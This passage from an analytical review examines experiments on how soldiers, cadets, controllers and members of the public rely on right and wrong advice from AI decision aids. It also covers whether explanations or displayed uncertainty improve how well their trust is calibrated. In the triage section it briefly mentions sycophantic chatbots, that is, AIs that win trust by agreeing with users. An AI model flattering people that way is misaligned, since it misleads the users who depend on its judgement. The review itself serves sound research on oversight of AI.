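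A better question would be "How likely is it that this advice is right?", because researchers can compare the answer with what happened. To calculate the Brier score, they count each outcome as 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, then average the squared differences between the outcomes and the stated probabilities. Lower scores are better. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 35% of the time in fog. If a quarter of cases have fog, it is right 80% of the time overall. An officer who always answers "80%" gets a Brier score of 0.16, while one who answers "95%" in clear weather and "35%" in fog gets 0.09. Both officers have the right level of trust on average, but the second scores better because they know to doubt the aid in fog.

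### Trials in which the advice was sometimes wrong

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recorded participants' answers before and after they received advice. The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

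In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was much more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this conclusion, because it seems to include rounds in which the correct advice merely confirmed the cadet's answer, and to treat keeping that answer as a rejection. Each cadet completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the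 paper's count of 516. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in it.

Since about half of the advice was right, the same counts give a rough idea of its overall effect. Cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. For the public, the figures were about 78 and 143, so the advice seems to have made their answers less accurate overall.

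Cadets also responded to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. In the experiment, however, advice from "tested" sources was no more likely to be right, so paying attention to the label could not improve anyone's answers. Doing so makes sense only if claims about testing are true, which a headquarters would have to check before buying the system.

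*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment on how trust ratings change when an aid's accuracy changes. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against air defences in an F-16 simulator, with the help of four uncrewed aircraft. The system combined sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and a score above 80% meant the target was real and not a decoy. After each decision, participants learned whether it had been correct.

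On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad ones. According to the paper's results section, eight of ten recommendations were right in the good missions and two of ten in the bad ones, though its design table describes two of the missions differently. The ratings show that participants trusted the system more when its recommendations were better, but not whether they trusted it too much or too little, because nobody told them that 1 meant "never right" and 5 meant "always right". If the scale did mean that, the ratings would correspond to 71% and 34%, and participants would have trusted the good system slightly too little and the bad one too much.

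Trust also depended heavily on the first few recommendations in a mission, and later changes in accuracy did not alter it significantly. Staff might therefore keep trusting a system that becomes less accurate when the opponent brings out decoys partway through an operation, especially as they, unlike the participants, may not find out at once that the advice was wrong. CAE, the training company where both researchers work, funded the experiment.

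Another trial found that people largely ignored the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each acted as the gunner of a remote weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The rules allowed the trainees to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Across the full set of clips, a third had correct labels imitating those of object-recognition software, a third had incorrect labels, and the rest had none.

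Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident in what they saw for themselves. The study could still have missed a modest effect. If trainees chose correctly in 80% of clips, the margin of error for comparing two kinds of label would be about 6 percentage points, and a difference of that size matters when the decision is whether to shoot someone.

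### What explanations changed

None of those three trials varied the explanation. The largest military experiment to do so is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky, one of its researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, but more detailed information removed it. Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

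This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the reported comparison is between software and human analysts, not between right and wrong advice. Suppose a strike is based on a mistaken identification, and 60% of participants approve it when an analyst recommends it, but only 50% when the software does. By this comparison they are averse to the algorithm, although half of them accepted its mistake. If more detail then raises approval of the software's recommendation to 60%, the aversion disappears and more people approve a bad strike. The abstract, which Schneier reproduced, also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" with explanations, which would be a benefit if it led people to reject more bad strikes.

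In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues recorded how people responded to right and wrong advice. In March 2025, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and about half of the participants also saw a SHAP calculation of how much the car's main features had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the car data so that its advice was right only half the time. On average, participants switched to a right answer 0.6 times and to a wrong one 1.0 times.

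People who found the AI more transparent switched more often in both directions. Perceived transparency seemed to have conflicting effects on wrong switches, and the harmful effects were larger overall. It was directly associated with fewer wrong switches, but also with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more wrong switches.

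The responsibility finding is worth testing on military staff. Officers know they will answer for their decisions, which may make them check more carefully than someone pricing a car online. But an officer can tell an inquiry that the headquarters approved the system, so the feeling of shared responsibility might be just as strong.

However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the feeling of transparency. Someone inclined to trust machines may find them transparent, competent and responsible, and also follow their bad advice, without the explanation causing any of this. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with wrong switches and 0.039 with right ones, and with 200 people, either could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that a feeling of transparency is no sign of good judgement, but it does not show that explanations cause bad judgement.

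The other experiments provide less evidence about reliance. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Software proposed new routes for aircraft that were about to come too close to each other. One display showed only the proposal, while the other added a heatmap of the routes the software had explored, with green where aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red where they would not.

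The controllers were more willing to use the tool when it showed the heatmap, and a brain-wave measure of their mental workload was lower. Both results were just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with *p*-values of 0.048 and 0.034. However, the team tested four such outcomes, and the standard correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets. The interviews were also less favourable to the heatmap than the questionnaires. Experts preferred the plain display because they feared the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information.

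Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made proposals easier to check or that controllers checked them less. Giving the controllers some unsafe proposals would have shown which. The lack of such a test is unfortunate because controllers resemble military staff more closely than most study participants do. They are professionals who make quick decisions from a map, and their mistakes can kill people.

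In the triage study that Smith, Bedoya and colleagues report in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), 263 people without medical training chose which casualties to treat. They then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Participants who were given no explanation tended to give lower ratings than those who could open one by pressing a button, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Ratings were almost the same whether the explanation appeared automatically or was available through the button.

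The paper's results do not support the abstract's claim that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Lacking an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 0.90 among those who agreed, so explanations made less difference to the people who agreed. This difference between the groups could be due to chance.

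The triage study was part of a DARPA programme on decisions where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer, so it cannot measure whether people's trust is calibrated. Its clearest result is that people trust a machine that agrees with them, which is a reason to worry about sycophantic chatbots.

An Australian project worked on explanations for military commanders. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, people who received explanations from an AI planning agent allocated resources better and trusted the agent more than those who received none. The university gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the gain was or whether the agent ever gave bad advice. The project has led to three more years of research on maritime intelligence.

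The abstract of a study by Pokorny on military logistics describes an experiment with 135 professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States. The experiment compared SHAP explanations, counterfactual explanations and confidence intervals in permissive, degraded and contested operating conditions. The type of explanation mainly affected how satisfied people were with it, while trust calibration depended mostly on the operating conditions. SHAP did best in contested conditions and counterfactuals in permissive ones.

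If this finding holds up, a supplier who chooses the explanation users like best may choose the wrong one for a contested operation. But the study had only about 15 people in each of its nine combinations of explanation and conditions, and the abstract does not define trust calibration. In a 12-week field study of 45 people, trust grew fastest with counterfactuals, though more trust is not necessarily better.

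### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that some explanations let people check the answer, while others only describe how the model reached it. The Australian trainees could look at the object in a stranger's hand, regardless of its label. Air traffic controllers could use the heatmap to see whether a left turn was safe. But a chart showing that low mileage raised an estimate does not help anyone judge whether a car is worth $15,000. The earlier experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles also fit this pattern, because their detailed displays showed intermediate calculations that a careful reader could check.

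None of these experiments compared a checkable explanation with an uncheckable one on the same task, so the pattern could have other causes. Researchers could test this directly with the rocket warning by showing half of the analysts how much each sighting contributed and letting the other half open the original footage. Some warnings would count the same sighting twice. The footage would help only if analysts opened it. If they opened it for 60% of the faulty warnings and recognized the duplicate in 80% of those, they would catch 48% of the errors.

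Expertise is another possible reason, but its effects vary. Cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, and experienced air traffic controllers were less willing than students to use the AI. But the pilots in the F-16 experiment were more trusting of technology at the start than the other participants, although they were also about 17 years older on average.

Expertise can mean knowing the task or knowing about AI, and West Point cadets had an advantage in both. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. They also scored higher on knowledge of and experience with AI. When Kahn and colleagues took both factors into account, neither predicted who would follow bad advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained. That difference could come from military training, from how West Point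 selects its students, or from the three years between the two surveys. An army cannot yet conclude from this that a course on AI would protect its staff from following bad advice.

Professionals may also need a different amount of detail, as with the landing zones. Studies of students are a poor guide to the right amount, but they can reveal problems such as a display that people misread.

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because the more difficult rounds in the West Point experiment changed both the time available and how much of the aircraft participants could see. In one of the four missions in the F-16 experiment, participants who felt busier followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer targets correctly. This does not fit the common idea that busy people rely on the machine, but the researchers found no such relationship in the other three missions.

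In a headquarters, much of the time pressure would come from the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. An officer who had to review all 50 in a ten-hour shift, with no breaks or other duties, would have 12 minutes for each. Trials with ten or twelve decisions do not show how carefully that officer would check the last target of the day.

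Reports from the field are also inconclusive. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports of Israeli operators approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the main decision was how much uncertainty to tolerate, and an explanation shown to the operator would have come too late to affect it.

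### The case for showing uncertainty

The best argument for displaying uncertainty is that staff cannot check everything. The aid that is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 35% of the time in fog will make about 4 errors in 75 clear cases and 16 in 25 foggy ones. If staff have time to check only 25 of these 100 cases and choose them at random, their checks will include about 5 of the 20 errors. If the screen shows the probability that the aid is right in each case, and staff check the 25 cases with the lowest probabilities, their checks will include about 16.

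A probability for each case would work well alongside an explanation. The probability would tell staff which cases to check, and the explanation's links to the evidence would help them find the mistake. With an explanation alone, staff would have to read it before they knew whether the case needed attention. A single overall figure such as "80% accurate" would be less useful, since it gives no reason to check one case before another.

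However, the displayed probability has to be right. The F-16 system also displayed a confidence score, but in the bad missions that score was misleading. Someone who followed the rule about scores above 80% would have attacked decoys. Participants could check the combined score by opening the data from individual aircraft, but the researchers did not test whether having this option reduced mistakes.

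Developers can check the aid's probabilities by collecting all the cases it rated at about 95% and counting how many were right. With 75 cases, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. They should repeat the test for each type of operation, including those with decoys. When the aid detects a case unlike anything in the test data, displaying "not tested in these conditions" would be less misleading than giving a precise number.

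There is less evidence on whether military staff would use the numbers well. The West Point cadets did respond to information about testing, which is encouraging, but that information described the source in general, not the case at hand. Pokorny's abstract lists confidence intervals as one of three types of explanation but does not name them as best in any condition. The argument for showing uncertainty is therefore strong, but the experimental support for it is weak.

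A trial that could settle this would vary both the explanation and the displayed uncertainty, and include enough wrong advice to detect a difference. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35%. They need about 170 decisions on wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time and each officer makes 20 decisions, that means at least 43 officers per display, and more in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Most of the military trials described here had more participants than that, so a large enough trial is feasible.

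Researchers can run a smaller study by making the aid wrong half the time, as Matschak and colleagues did. But officers would soon stop listening to such an aid, and their behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would treat one that is usually right. The errors that matter most in a headquarters are probably the rare ones that come after weeks of good advice. *From transparency to trust* (2026), a doctoral project on object detection for defence, includes a planned test of whether explanations lead to overreliance when an aid's reliability changes.
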